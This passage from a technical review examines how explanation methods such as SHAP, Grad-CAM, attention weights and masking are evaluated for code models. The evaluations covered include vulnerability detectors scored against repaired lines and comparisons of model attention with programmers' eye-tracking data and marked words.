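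Vitale and colleagues tested FeatureSHAP by inserting irrelevant sentences, such as one about zebras finding their way through caves, and keeping only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same. Across four models and two tasks, FeatureSHAP gave these sentences average scores between 0.010 and 0.049, compared with 0.16 to 0.19 for random scoring. These results are reassuring, but the test favors FeatureSHAP because the method measures what happens when parts of the prompt are removed. In the cases they kept, removing the inserted sentence from the full prompt changes nothing, so the sentence can score above zero only if it affects the output when other parts are missing too.

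In a harder version of the test, Vitale and colleagues inserted a phrase from another prompt in the same benchmark. For comparison, they showed GPT-5-mini the prompt and the output and asked it to guess the scores. Its average scores for the irrelevant phrase ranged from 0.014 to 0.031, close to FeatureSHAP's 0.009 to 0.035, and were lower than FeatureSHAP's in three of the eight settings. So GPT-5-mini could identify the irrelevant phrase just by reading the prompt and output. Neither test shows whether FeatureSHAP ranks the relevant parts correctly, and Vitale and colleagues note that low scores for irrelevant parts are necessary but not enough.

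### Comparing a wrong token with a right one

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study why a model generating code wrote one token instead of another. They find the first token at which an answer goes wrong and a replacement that would have corrected it. They then take the difference between the two tokens' scores before softmax and trace it back through the layers to the input. In the resulting heat map, red marks tokens that pushed the model towards the mistake, and blue marks tokens that pushed it towards the correction.

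In one of Tan and colleagues' cases, a function should return the even digits between `a` and `b`, regardless of which is larger. Qwen3-0.6B began its loop with `range(a`, which fails when `a` is larger, whereas `range(min` would have led to a correct solution. In the heat map, the `(a` in the function's first line strongly supported the mistake. That support was much weaker in the larger Qwen3-8B. Tan and colleagues class `(a` as an irrelevant token that received too much weight, but this is debatable, since a correct solution also needs the variable `a`.

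Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was enough, on average, to make the model stop making the mistake. This is a successful deletion test, although the model did not necessarily choose the right token instead.

The method applies to only a minority of failures. Of 270 faulty programs from the coding benchmark EvalPlus, 19.6%, or about 53, had a single wrong token that the model had clearly preferred and whose replacement corrected the answer. This requirement excludes programs with a mistaken overall plan. Tan and colleagues judged that the heat map revealed the reason for the failure in most of the remaining coding cases. They judged the maps by hand, already knowing which token was wrong, so the result partly reflects how plausible the maps looked.

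### Changing the model's internal features

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of faulty code in the internal computation of the model that writes it. For each line that Gemma-2-2B generates, the method builds an attribution graph, which shows how the input tokens and the model's internal features contribute to the output. It obtains these features by replacing each feed-forward block with a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the block using a small number of active features at a time. A classifier then uses properties of the graph, such as its density and number of active features, to predict whether the line is correct.

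The usual measure for such a classifier is AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen faulty line as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. The classifier scored 79.9% for Python, 72.2% for C++ and 68.1% for Java. Methods based on the model's confidence mostly scored near the 50% expected from guessing. The graphs therefore contain some information about correctness, but not enough for a dependable bug detector. To catch 95% of the faulty Python lines, the classifier would also have to flag 78% of the correct ones.

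He et al. describe the warning signs as universal across programming languages, but their results hardly support this. On Python, a classifier trained on Java scored 55.4% and one trained on C++ scored 53.2%. The labels are also uncertain, because GPT-4o labeled each line and the researchers ran no tests to confirm the labels. They also don't compare the graphs with simple properties of the code, such as line length, which could affect both graph size and the chance of an error.

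They also changed the model's computation directly. While writing a binary search, the model produced `high = mid`, which can make the loop run forever. When they switched off one feature in the middle layers, the model wrote the correct `high = mid - 1`. This shows that the feature influenced that line, which they could not have established from the graph alone. But they describe only this case in detail, and do not report how often such repairs succeed or whether switching off other features would have worked as well. The objection to deletion also applies here in a different form, since forcing a feature to zero may put the network in a state that no real program would produce.

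## Testing heat maps against known vulnerable lines

Deletion tests compare a heat map with the model's own behaviour. In vulnerability detection, researchers can also check whether the map highlights the lines that programmers changed to repair the flaw, which the version history records. Most other code tasks have no such record. For example, nobody can look up which lines of a function ought to determine its summary. Vulnerability detection has therefore become the main test of Grad-CAM on code.

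Much of the evidence comes from Big-Vul, a collection of C and C++ functions that some papers call the Fan dataset after its first author. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024) report in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* that it contains 188,636 functions from 348 open-source projects. The 10,900 vulnerable functions come with the line-by-line changes that repaired them. The other common source is SARD, a database of test programs with their faulty lines marked.

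### Scoring a highlight on one function

```c
1  int store(char *input) {
2      char buffer[16];
3      int length = strlen(input);
4      strcpy(buffer, input);
5      log_text(buffer);
6      return length;
7  }
```

Line 4 writes past the end of `buffer` if the input has 16 or more characters. Suppose the programmer fixed this by replacing line 4 with a copy operation that stops at the end of the buffer, and a heat map ranks the five statements in the order 5, 2, 4, 3, 6.

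| Highlighted lines | Includes the faulty line | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | No | 0% | 0% |
| 5, 2, 4 | Yes | 33% | 100% |
| 5, 2, 4, 3, 6 | Yes | 20% | 100% |

Top-*k* accuracy is the share of functions whose *k* highest-scoring lines include at least one faulty line. This function counts as a failure at *k* = 1 and a success at *k* = 3. Line overlap is stricter because it measures precision and recall over every line, as in the comparisons with syntax trees.

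Random guessing can produce a high top-*k* accuracy. Three lines picked at random from these five have a 60% chance of including line 4. If a function has 20 statements and three are faulty, five random picks also have about a 60% chance of including at least one faulty statement.

Whether a heat map passes also depends on how the programmer repaired the flaw and which lines the scoring rule accepts. Adding `if (length >= 16) return -1;` after line 3 would also fix the flaw, but it changes no line of the original function. For such repairs, Li, Wang and Nguyen (2021), in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-Grained Interpretations*, accept any statement with a data or control dependency on the added line. Here that covers lines 3 to 6, so almost any highlight would count as correct. Chu and colleagues count only statements that the repair deleted or modified.

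### Attention and gradients in IVDetect and LineVul

Li and colleagues' detector, IVDetect, represents a function as a graph of statements linked by data and control dependencies. A graph network classifies the function. A separate method, GNNExplainer, explains the prediction by adjusting a mask over the links until a small part of the graph gives nearly the same prediction as the whole.

Li and colleagues compared it with two baselines, the link weights of a graph attention network and the gradients of the training loss with respect to the links. They scored explanations of different sizes on Big-Vul functions that the detector had correctly flagged. The table gives the share of explanations that included at least one relevant statement.

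| Statements in the explanation | Attention | Gradient | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | 41% | 43% | 54% |
| 5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |
| 10 | 65% | 67% | 73% |

The abstract reports improvements of up to 400%, which is the rise from 1% to 5% in the first row. If only one of 20 statements were faulty, picking one at random would also be right 5% of the time. At five statements, GNNExplainer's lead is eight percentage points. Li and colleagues do not report how random highlights would score, and their rule for added lines is generous, so it is hard to judge how good 67% is.

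The attention weights come from a different kind of network from IVDetect's, so the gap may be partly due to the networks rather than the explainers. Li and colleagues also used the repaired statements as labels when they trained the interpretation model. An explainer trained this way can learn where repairs usually fall and find faulty lines without showing what the detector computed.

LineVul, the 2022 transformer discussed earlier in connection with Shah and colleagues' study of faulty data, ranks lines by the total attention on their tokens, which favours long lines. If every token in `store` received 0.05, line 3 would score 0.40 with its eight tokens and line 6 would score 0.15 with its three. Ranking lines by length alone would therefore be a useful baseline. LineVul is a strong detector, but a model can classify functions well while its attention weights rank their lines badly.

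### Grad-CAM against the repaired lines

Chu and colleagues used Grad-CAM as one of six baselines for their method, CFExplainer. CFExplainer searches for the smallest set of links in a function's code graph whose removal makes the detector classify the function as safe. They trained four graph networks on Big-Vul and limited each explanation to eight links. They counted an explanation as correct if it included at least one statement that the repair deleted or modified.

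| Explainer | GCN | GGNN | GIN | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.9% | 56.1% | 44.2% | 41.9% |
| GNNExplainer | 59.1% | 61.3% | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| CFExplainer | 61.2% | 61.3% | 60.1% | 53.8% |

Grad-CAM did worse than GNNExplainer on every network, but all the methods had poor precision, with only 11% to 15% of the statements in a typical explanation being part of the repair. CFExplainer's lead is uncertain because Chu and colleagues tuned its main setting separately for each network but took the baselines' settings from earlier work.

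They attribute Grad-CAM's low score to its gradients, which they think lead it to highlight statements that correlate with the detector's hidden information rather than with the vulnerability. This would be a fault in a tool for finding bugs, but it could mean that Grad-CAM is explaining the detector well.

The detectors' weak performance is some reason to take this possibility seriously. They found only 45% to 53% of the vulnerable functions. Their accuracy was 71% to 72%, but labeling every function safe would have scored about 67%, since the published precision and recall imply that about a third of the test functions were vulnerable. Although Chu and colleagues explained only the correctly flagged functions, a weak detector can flag a function correctly for a bad reason.

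The flaw that Draelos and Carin found in Grad-CAM is a less likely cause, because these networks average the embeddings of all the statements before classifying the function. A more plausible cause is that the networks mix information between neighbouring nodes. Each network has two layers, so a node up to two links from the faulty line may get its high score from that line.

*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) makes a wider comparison, covering ten explainers and seven detectors on SARD and Big-Vul. It distinguishes the lines that trigger a vulnerability from the lines that a repair changes. For example, one SARD function allocates 50 bytes and later calls `memmove` to copy 99 bytes from that buffer. The `memmove` call triggers the vulnerability, but the repair only enlarges the allocation a few lines earlier.

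On SARD, Grad-CAM was the best of the five graph explainers at finding triggering lines. It covered up to about 80% of them for the detector DeepWuKong but did much worse for the detector Reveal. The other four explainers usually did worse than random highlights. On Big-Vul, where only repaired lines have labels, all five did worse than random for Reveal and Devign.

Two real cases illustrate these averages. Reveal correctly flagged a function in the network tool tcpdump and one in the download tool curl. The curl repair changed `len -= cut` to `len -= cut + 1`. None of the five explainers highlighted the line that needed changing in either function, and their highlights differed widely.

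Grad-CAM is better suited to image-based detectors because they use convolutional networks. Cheng and colleagues mention VulCNN, which turns programs into images and uses Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, to explain its predictions. The bright region still has to be matched to particular lines of code, and checking whether those lines are the vulnerable ones requires line-level labels.

### Faithful highlights on the wrong lines

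Cheng and colleagues also masked the highlighted statements to measure fidelity, which for graph networks is the comprehensiveness score from the previous section. The table gives their results for IVDetect on part of SARD, with five highlighted statements per function.

| Explainer | Fidelity | Triggering lines covered | Repaired lines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.93 | 12% | 68% |
| GNN-LRP | 0.85 | 41% | 89% |
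| GNNExplainer | 0.64 | 61% | 63% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.53 | 61% | 83% |
| PGExplainer | 0.45 | 49% | 66% |

DeepLift and GNN-LRP both pass a relevance score backwards through the network, and PGExplainer trains a second network to predict which links matter. DeepLift is the most faithful method but finds the fewest triggering lines. Grad-CAM and GNNExplainer tie on triggering lines, and GNN-LRP does best on repaired lines.

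Much of this disagreement comes from how detectors learn. They train on vulnerable and safe functions, and in SARD many of the safe ones are repaired copies of the vulnerable ones. The network can tell the two versions of the function above apart by the size of the allocation, but not by the `memmove` call, which appears in both. A faithful explanation should therefore highlight the allocation, even though a security engineer might look for the call.

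Masking whole groups of lines supports this account. When Cheng and colleagues masked all the triggering lines, IVDetect's probability fell by only 0.03 on average, compared with 0.21 when they masked the repaired lines. Grad-CAM's high coverage of triggering lines therefore looks less like a strength, since it highlights many lines that the detector hardly needs. But the mixing of neighbours may also have affected this result. Data flow links the allocation to the `memmove` call, so the call's final embedding can contain the size of the buffer.

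To test whether training data could change which lines Grad-CAM highlights, Cheng and colleagues retrained the detector Reveal on pairs of functions that differed almost only in the repaired lines. With five statements highlighted, Grad-CAM's coverage of repaired lines rose from 37% to 64%, and its coverage of triggering lines fell from 56% to 35%. Grad-CAM itself had not changed, so the difference came from the detector. A poor localisation score for Grad-CAM can therefore result partly from what the detector learned in training.

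Other results from this experiment are less consistent. PGExplainer's coverage of repaired lines fell from 59% to 46% after retraining. Masking the repaired lines lowered Reveal's probability by 0.15, compared with 0.18 before retraining, although the detector was supposed to rely on them more by then. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to a flaw in the masking test and conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations of vulnerability detectors.

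That conclusion is right for finding bugs, because a highlight can have high fidelity to the model and still miss the flaw. But it goes too far when the aim is to understand the detector, since an accurate explanation of a network that relies on irrelevant features has to point to those features.

To further support their view, Cheng and colleagues made 100 random changes to each function, masking one to three tokens or statements at a time. Across the seven detectors, between 43% and 90% of the changes that reversed the detector's prediction touched neither a triggering line nor a repaired one.

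These figures should be compared with what random changes would produce. If the relevant lines make up a tenth of a function and changes of each size are equally common, about 81% of random changes will miss those lines entirely. In that case, if 78% of the changes that reversed a detector's verdict missed them, the detector would be slightly more sensitive to the relevant lines than to the rest. The measurement shows that changes outside the relevant lines can reverse verdicts, but it doesn't show that detectors ignore the flaw.

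### A bad explainer, a shortcut or a wrong label

Suppose a heat map of `store` is brightest on `log_text(buffer)`. The explainer may have misrepresented the detector, or it may have shown accurately that the detector has learned to associate logging calls with vulnerable functions. The label may also be wrong, if the commit that repaired the function changed the logging call for an unrelated reason, or if the function was never vulnerable. A localisation score is the same in all these cases.

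Tests that use no heat map can show whether a detector relies on a shortcut. Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, describe one that shrinks a program by delta debugging, as SIVAND does, while the detector keeps calling it vulnerable. The researcher then checks whether the bug is still there. One of their example programs is

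```c
void foo(int a) {int b = 10; int buf[10]; a + 3; buf[b] = 1;}
```

The last statement writes to position 10 of an array whose positions run from 0 to 9. If a detector still flags the program as vulnerable after the reduction has removed that statement, something else in the program is enough to produce the prediction. Suneja and colleagues show an example of this with a detector that has an F1 of 97%. A heat map that missed the bug in that program could therefore have been faithful to the detector.

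The objection about strange inputs also applies to this test, and a detector can use the bug in the full program even if other tokens would have been enough for its prediction. However, training can change the result. Suneja and colleagues simplified programs, checked whether each still contained the original bug, and added them to the training data. Reducing a program to code sufficient for the detector's prediction then preserved the bug in up to 4.8 times as many cases.

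Cheng and colleagues tried the opposite approach and fixed the bug in unfamiliar ways. In the `memmove` example, this could mean copying fewer bytes instead of enlarging the allocation. They repaired 100 correctly flagged functions by hand for each type of vulnerability, using only tokens that already occurred in SARD. The seven detectors classified between 10% and 32% of these new repairs as safe, which was 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the original repairs. The detectors had apparently learned what the usual repairs look like rather than what makes the code safe.

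The researchers found a shortcut in DeepWuKong by accident. The detector's preprocessing replaces variable names with numbered ones such as `VAR1`, and it had sometimes given the same variable different numbers in the vulnerable and repaired versions of the code. DeepWuKong classified both versions correctly, but when the researchers changed the numbering, it got both wrong. An explainer that highlighted the variable names would have revealed what the detector was using, even though the highlight would have looked like the explainer's mistake.

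Heat maps can also suggest that a model relies on shortcuts, but they can't confirm it. *Can explainability and deep-learning be used for localizing vulnerabilities in source code?* (Marchetto, 2024) applied SHAP to two detectors of vulnerable Java methods, VulDeePecker and JavaBERT. For VulDeePecker, the word `public` and the opening bracket were among the ten most important features in 99% of the methods. They were also the most common top features for JavaBERT, but in only about a third of the methods.

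Marchetto reads this as evidence of spurious correlations. That is plausible, but `public` is also common in safe methods, so the word alone can hardly separate the two groups. SHAP also began with every token masked, and the detectors often gave that empty input a score of around 0.9, which left little for individual tokens to add. A token could therefore rank high with a tiny contribution. Replacing `public` with `protected` and running the detector again would be a better test of Marchetto's interpretation.

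In the same experiment, the models detected vulnerable methods much better than their SHAP scores located the faulty statements. The F1 scores for the two tasks were 88% and 41% for JavaBERT, and 60% and 29% for VulDeePecker. Balanced accuracy in locating the statements was 56% for JavaBERT and 51% for VulDeePecker, where guessing would give 50%. Marchetto found it somewhat encouraging that missed statements were usually close to selected ones. But the method selected about half of all statements for JavaBERT and 69% for VulDeePecker, so most statements would have had a selected one nearby anyway.

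Cheng and colleagues cite an audit that found label error rates of 20% to 71% in existing real-world vulnerability datasets. A repair commit often contains unrelated edits, and a later commit may change the same function again, which leaves one version labelled both safe and vulnerable. Cheng and colleagues counted such versions as vulnerable. If the marked lines are wrong in a fifth of the functions, a heat map that highlights exactly the vulnerable lines will still fail the test in most of those functions.

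SARD is a useful control because its programs come with their faults marked. Highlights miss the flaw on SARD as well as on Big-Vul, so bad labels in Big-Vul do not fully explain the misses. For SySeVR, a detector that reads token sequences, masking the seven tokens chosen by the explainer LIME lowered the predicted probability by 0.86, against 0.13 for random tokens. LIME's tokens covered 21% of the tokens in the repaired lines, random ones covered 15%, and a perfect choice of seven would have covered 86%. LIME had found tokens that strongly affected SySeVR's prediction, but most of them were outside the lines that needed repair. A shortcut learned by SySeVR explains this better than a fault in LIME or a wrong label.

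### Highlights that move when the code is edited

If renaming a variable doesn't change a model's prediction, a programmer would expect the explanation to stay roughly the same too. In *Robin*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on two classifiers, one that identifies a program's author and one that identifies the task it performs. They made edits that preserved what the program did, kept those that left the prediction unchanged, and compared the ten most important features before and after. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features the two lists share divided by the number that occur in either. Two lists of ten with five features in common score 0.33.

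| Explainer | Author classifier | Task classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| LEMNA | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Method by Zou and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Robin | 0.93 | 0.53 |

LIME and LEMNA approximate the classifier around a single input by sampling variations of it, and they can produce different lists of important features when run twice on the same program. Zou and colleagues' method, originally designed for vulnerability detectors, was steadier but still unreliable. In a program that compares two strings, renaming the variables left only one of the method's top five features in place.

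Some of this movement may be legitimate. Naming habits are good evidence of authorship, so renaming the variables can force a classifier to rely on something else, even if it still predicts the right author. An accurate explanation would then have to change. The table doesn't distinguish such cases from noise in the explainer.

Robin's stability also comes from its design, which trains one network to select important features and rewards it for making the same selection on the original and edited programs. When the author classifier received only the features Robin selected, it repeated its original prediction in 14% of cases, compared with 33% for the method by Zou and colleagues. A second classifier, trained on Robin's selections, matched the original prediction in 93% of cases. The selected features clearly contain information about the author, but the 14% result gives little reason to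 think the original classifier relied on them.

The experiment did not include vulnerability detectors, attention or Grad-CAM. Attention and Grad-CAM do not use random sampling, so a fixed model always produces the same map for the same program. Their maps can still change after a harmless edit, and the DeepWuKong case suggests that they should change for some detectors.

### Combining attention with gradients

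Since attention and gradients both have weaknesses, some researchers combine them. Haque, Ali and colleagues (2025) do this in ExplainVulD, the detector they present in *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks*. Its final layer gives each node of the program graph an attention weight, which determines how much the node contributes to the embedding of the whole function. To explain a prediction, the detector combines these weights with the gradients of the classification loss with respect to the input.

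Averaging is the simplest way to combine two scores, and it makes sense when both estimate the same quantity with independent errors, like two thermometers in one room. But attention measures a share of a mixture, while gradients measure sensitivity to small changes. Both scores also come from the same network, so if the detector relies on a shortcut, both may highlight it, and averaging them will not remove it.

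The result of averaging also depends on how the researcher scales the gradients. The table uses invented scores for three statements in a function that copies its input into a buffer.

| Statement | Attention | Gradient | Average, gradients scaled to sum to 1 | Average, largest gradient scaled to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `char buffer[100];` | 0.65 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| `strcpy(buffer, input);` | 0.25 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
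| `return process(buffer);` | 0.10 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

The declaration ranks first under one scaling and the unsafe copy ranks first under the other. Neither scaling is more correct, because the average doesn't correspond to any quantity in the network. Input times gradient is easier to defend because it at least estimates a contribution to the score.

Combining attention and gradient scores could still be useful if it found faulty lines more often than either score alone. Haque and colleagues evaluated ExplainVulD on the ReVeal dataset, where it reached an F1 of 48.23% for detecting vulnerable functions. But ReVeal has labels only for whole functions, so it can't be used to check whether the highlighted lines are the vulnerable ones. Big-Vul would allow that check, which could compare the combined score with attention alone, gradients alone and randomly chosen lines.

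## Comparing heat maps with what programmers look at

There is no ground truth for what a heat map should highlight in summarisation or code generation, so researchers often compare the map with the attention of people doing the same task.

### Recording human attention

An eye tracker records where a person looks on the screen. Researchers mostly analyse fixations, periods of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds in which the eye stays still. They rely on the eye-mind assumption from psychology, which *EyeLayer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes as the idea that fixation length reflects the time a person needs to process what they see. A long fixation may therefore mean that a word is important, or just that it is hard to read. The recorded position is also approximate. In *Follow-up Attention*, Paltenghi and colleagues credited each fixation to four characters on either side and to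 the lines directly above and below, so a fixation on the minus sign in `max_value - min_value` would count as attention to parts of both names.

A cheaper method, which needs no special equipment, blurs all the code except the part around the cursor. Huber, Paltenghi and Pradel (2023), in *Where to Look When Repairing Code?*, built an editor that shows the token under the cursor or mouse and three tokens on each side. A token's score is the share of the session during which it was visible. To check the editor, they asked ten people questions whose answers lay in a small known area, usually about two lines in snippets averaging 47 lines. On average, 69.3% of the recorded attention fell in that area, and some of the rest was probably time spent finding it. However, the editor counts visible tokens as seen even when the person looks away from the screen. Paltenghi and colleagues also object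 that reading through a small window can change how people explore code.

Researchers can also ask programmers to mark the words they consider important. This method misses words that programmers use without noticing, and it usually gives every marked word the same weight.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose a task description reads "Return the largest even number in a list of integers". A programmer marks "largest", "even", "number" and "list". The five brightest words in a heat map are "largest", "even", "list", "Return" and "of".

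| | Heat map highlights | Heat map does not highlight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer marks | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Programmer does not mark | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The programmer and the heat map agree on seven of the ten words, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.7, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each side highlighted as many words as it actually did but chose them at random. *p*ₑ is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.40.

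Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

The observed disagreement *D*ₒ is 0.3. The expected disagreement *D*ₑ is the chance that two decisions drawn from the pool of all 20 differ. Of these decisions, 9 are "important" and 11 are "not important", so *D*ₑ is 2 × 9 × 11 / (20 × 19) = 0.52 and alpha is 0.42. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing answers.

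When the heat map and the data on programmers' attention both give every token a numerical score, researchers usually report Spearman's rank correlation. Like Kendall's τ, it ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

### Naming methods and repairing bugs

In *Thinking Like a Developer?* (2021), Paltenghi and Pradel collected 1,508 attention maps from 91 people who read Java methods through an unblurring interface and summarised them by choosing names. They compared these maps with the attention of a convolutional network and a transformer, each with regular attention and with copy attention, which selects input tokens to copy into the output. In slides about the study, Pradel and Paltenghi (2023) give these average correlations with human attention, counting a prediction as accurate if its F1 is at least 0.5.

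| Attention | All methods | Accurate predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, regular | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Convolutional network, copy | 0.49 | 0.55 |
| Transformer, regular | −0.20 | 0.02 |
| Transformer, copy | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Copy attention probably does well because it directly affects which words enter the name, and a person naming a method also looks for words to reuse. In one example, the body of a method named `updateState` repeatedly uses `state`. Plotting the transformer's regular attention instead would give a very different heat map of the same network.

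Pradel and Paltenghi conclude that more human-like predictions are more accurate. The table supports a correlation, but methods that are easy to name could produce it without any benefit from human-like attention. If the words of a method's name appear prominently in its body, people and models will both find them, and the model will also tend to choose the right name.

Huber and colleagues had 27 developers fix 16 small Java programs in 98 sessions. Both the developers and the two models knew which line was faulty. The average correlation with developers was 0.35 for SequenceR, which is based on an LSTM, and 0.44 for Recoder, a transformer that reads the syntax tree. Between developers it was 0.56, a more realistic target than 1. Before averaging, Huber and colleagues discarded every pair whose correlation was not statistically significant. This removes mainly correlations near zero, so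 all three averages are probably too high.

SequenceR and Recoder both agreed moderately with developers overall, but they distributed their attention very differently. SequenceR gave 67.1% of its attention to the faulty line and Recoder gave it 12.7%, compared with 36.8% for developers. Developers also concentrated on operators, which neither model did.

Although the models' attention agreed moderately with where developers looked, the models were much worse at fixing bugs. Developers submitted a correct fix in 67.3% of sessions, whereas under 3% of the models' proposed fixes were correct. Huber and colleagues suggest that higher agreement may indicate a better repair model, because Recoder, which agreed more with developers, had beaten SequenceR in earlier work. In their own experiment, however, SequenceR fixed six of the bugs and Recoder five.

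### Predicting the next line

*Follow-up Attention* used eye tracking with 25 developers in 92 sessions as they answered questions about Python, C++ and C# programs, such as what would happen if a certain call were missing. The average correlation with developers' attention was 0.23 (0.22 in the results section) for CodeGen, a decoder with 16 billion parameters, 0.20 for InCoder, and 0.04 for GPT-J, a model trained mainly on English.

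Paltenghi and colleagues then tried to predict where a developer would look next. Their method treats successive layers a little like successive glances. It links token *i* to token *j* when the tokens that attend to *i* in one layer resemble those that attended to *j* in the previous layer. For each starting token, the method ranks lines by adding up these links over all layers.

In their abstract, Paltenghi and colleagues report that this method predicts the next line with 47% accuracy, against 42.3% for a baseline. Both figures measure the overlap between two sets of three lines. For each starting token, they took the three lines most strongly connected to it in the developer's session and counted how many were among the method's top three. The baseline made the same prediction from another developer's session on the same question, so CodeGen's attention predicted a developer's path slightly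 better than another developer's path did.

CodeGen's attention could help an editor suggest where to look next, but its ability to predict where developers look is weak evidence that the model reasons like them. Attention from the earliest layers worked particularly well, and Paltenghi and colleagues suggest that the initial token embeddings might contain much of the useful information. These predictions may need little more than knowing which tokens resemble each other. CodeGen also gave a correct or partly correct answer only 39.3% of the time, compared with almost 70% for developers.

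### Gaze and SHAP in code summarisation

Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (2024), used SHAP so that they could include closed models. They compared the SHAP scores for six models, including GPT-4 and Code Llama, with the fixations of 27 programmers summarising Java methods. Model scores and any given measure of human gaze had a statistically significant correlation on at most 22% of the 68 methods for any model, compared with about 85% for the scores of two models.

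The models may focus on the same tokens as each other but on different tokens from people. SHAP could also favour certain tokens regardless of the model, which would make the models look more alike than they are. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP may be the wrong tool for this task.

One study found no sign that summaries were better when a model's focus was closer to human gaze. This is limited evidence, because the analysis included only the methods with a significant correlation, which excluded most of the data. One expert rated all the summaries.

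### Twelve ways to measure one model's attention

Kou and colleagues compared people and models on English task descriptions rather than code. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 Python tasks, 974 from the MBPP benchmark and the rest from HumanEval. Descriptions averaged 29.6 words, of which the programmers marked an average of seven. The programmers agreed on four categories of important words (data types, operations, conditions and properties) and then labeled the remaining HumanEval tasks and MBPP. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.72 on those HumanEval tasks and 0.73 on MBPP, so even two people using the same rules fell well short of perfect agreement.

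The study covered six models and twelve ways of computing their attention:

- Six methods added up attention weights from the first layer, the last layer or all layers, either while the model read the description or while it wrote the code.
- Four used saliency or input times gradient, in the same two phases.
- SHAP deleted words from the description.
- Masking replaced one word at a time with the best guess of BERT, the English encoder discussed earlier, and measured how much the generated code changed.

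The table gives alpha for the five highest-scoring words, with a selection of the methods.

| Method | CodeGen-2.7B | CodeParrot-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| SHAP | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Input × gradient, writing | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Attention, first layer, reading | −0.17 | 0.10 |
| Attention, last layer, reading | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Attention, all layers, writing | 0.03 | 0.28 |

For CodeGen, agreement with programmers ranges from worse than chance to modest, depending on the method. About 24% of words picked at random would be important ones. Masking had a precision of 52%, and first-layer attention only 10%. Adding up attention during reading favours early tokens, because more tokens can attend to them in a decoder, but this can't fully explain the low precision of first-layer attention. Its alpha was also −0.17 during writing, when every generated token could attend to the entire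 description.

Kou and colleagues conclude that masking agrees best with programmers and recommend it to other researchers. Masking had the highest average agreement for the top five words, but it did not score highest on every model. On CodeParrot, last-layer attention scored 0.38 and masking 0.29 for the top five words, and 0.48 and 0.28 for the top ten.

Some of masking's success may also come from BERT rather than from the code model. When BERT correctly predicts a masked word from its context, as it often can with a word such as "the", the description stays the same, so the word should appear to have no effect, however the code model uses it. Words that are hard to predict are more likely to be the properties and conditions that programmers marked. This would help explain why masking gave similar alphas, between 0.25 and 0.29, for all five open models.

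Kou and colleagues also report that models and programmers disagree in every setting, but the top-20 results exaggerate the disagreement. Suppose a description has 30 words, seven of them marked, and a heat map highlights 20 words that include all seven. This is the best possible result for 20 words, but alpha would be only 0.14 because of the 13 extra words. Masking's average alpha therefore falls from 0.27 for the top five words to 0.12 for the top 20 largely because too many words are highlighted.

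GPT-4 had the lowest agreement with programmers under masking, with an alpha of 0.04 for the top five words. Kou and colleagues suggest that very large models may have developed a strategy unlike that of programmers. Under SHAP, however, GPT-4's alpha of 0.12 tied for the highest of the six models, so its apparent difference from the others depends on the method. None of these scores tracked ability. CodeParrot reached the highest agreement in the study but solved 3.58% of the tasks at the first attempt, whereas GPT-4 solved 67%.

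### Explaining wrong programs

Kou and colleagues also used masking to examine 211 incorrect programs, 172 from CodeGen and 39 from GPT-4. They judged that attention could explain 57 of the errors, or 27% (31% for CodeGen and 8% for GPT-4). In one case, the task was to match an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s, but CodeGen's function required at least one "b". None of the words that received the most attention came from the phrase "followed by zero or more".

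In 25 of the 57 cases, the model attended to the right word but used it wrongly. When asked for the *n*th Bell number, which counts the ways to divide a set into groups, CodeGen gave high attention to "bell" but computed a factorial. The heat map highlights the relevant word but doesn't explain the mistake. In the other 32 programs, or 15% of the sample, the model appeared to overlook something.

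Even those cases need a comparison with correct programs, because Kou and colleagues analysed only failures. For CodeGen, the ten highest-scoring words under masking covered about 69% of the words that programmers had marked, so some important words would often be missing. If they are missing just as often when the program is correct, their absence is weak evidence of why a program failed.

### What programmers preferred

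In the same study, 22 students rated heat maps for eight tasks from 1 to 7. Each map highlighted ten words and came from SHAP, input times gradient or attention weights. The students rated whether the highlights matched their own attention, giving SHAP an average of 5.13, input times gradient 4.59 and attention weights 3.62. They also thought SHAP explained the model's success or failure best, and were most interested in seeing it in their own work.

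These ratings conflict with the measured agreement. For CodeGen's top ten words, agreement with the marked words had an alpha of 0.17 for SHAP and 0.31 for input times gradient. The students may have judged importance differently from the two programmers who marked the dataset, or the eight tasks may have been unusual. The paper also describes the attention map as last-layer weights in the method but as weights from all layers in the results. The students did not rate masking, which had the best average agreement.

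### A model trained to predict gaze

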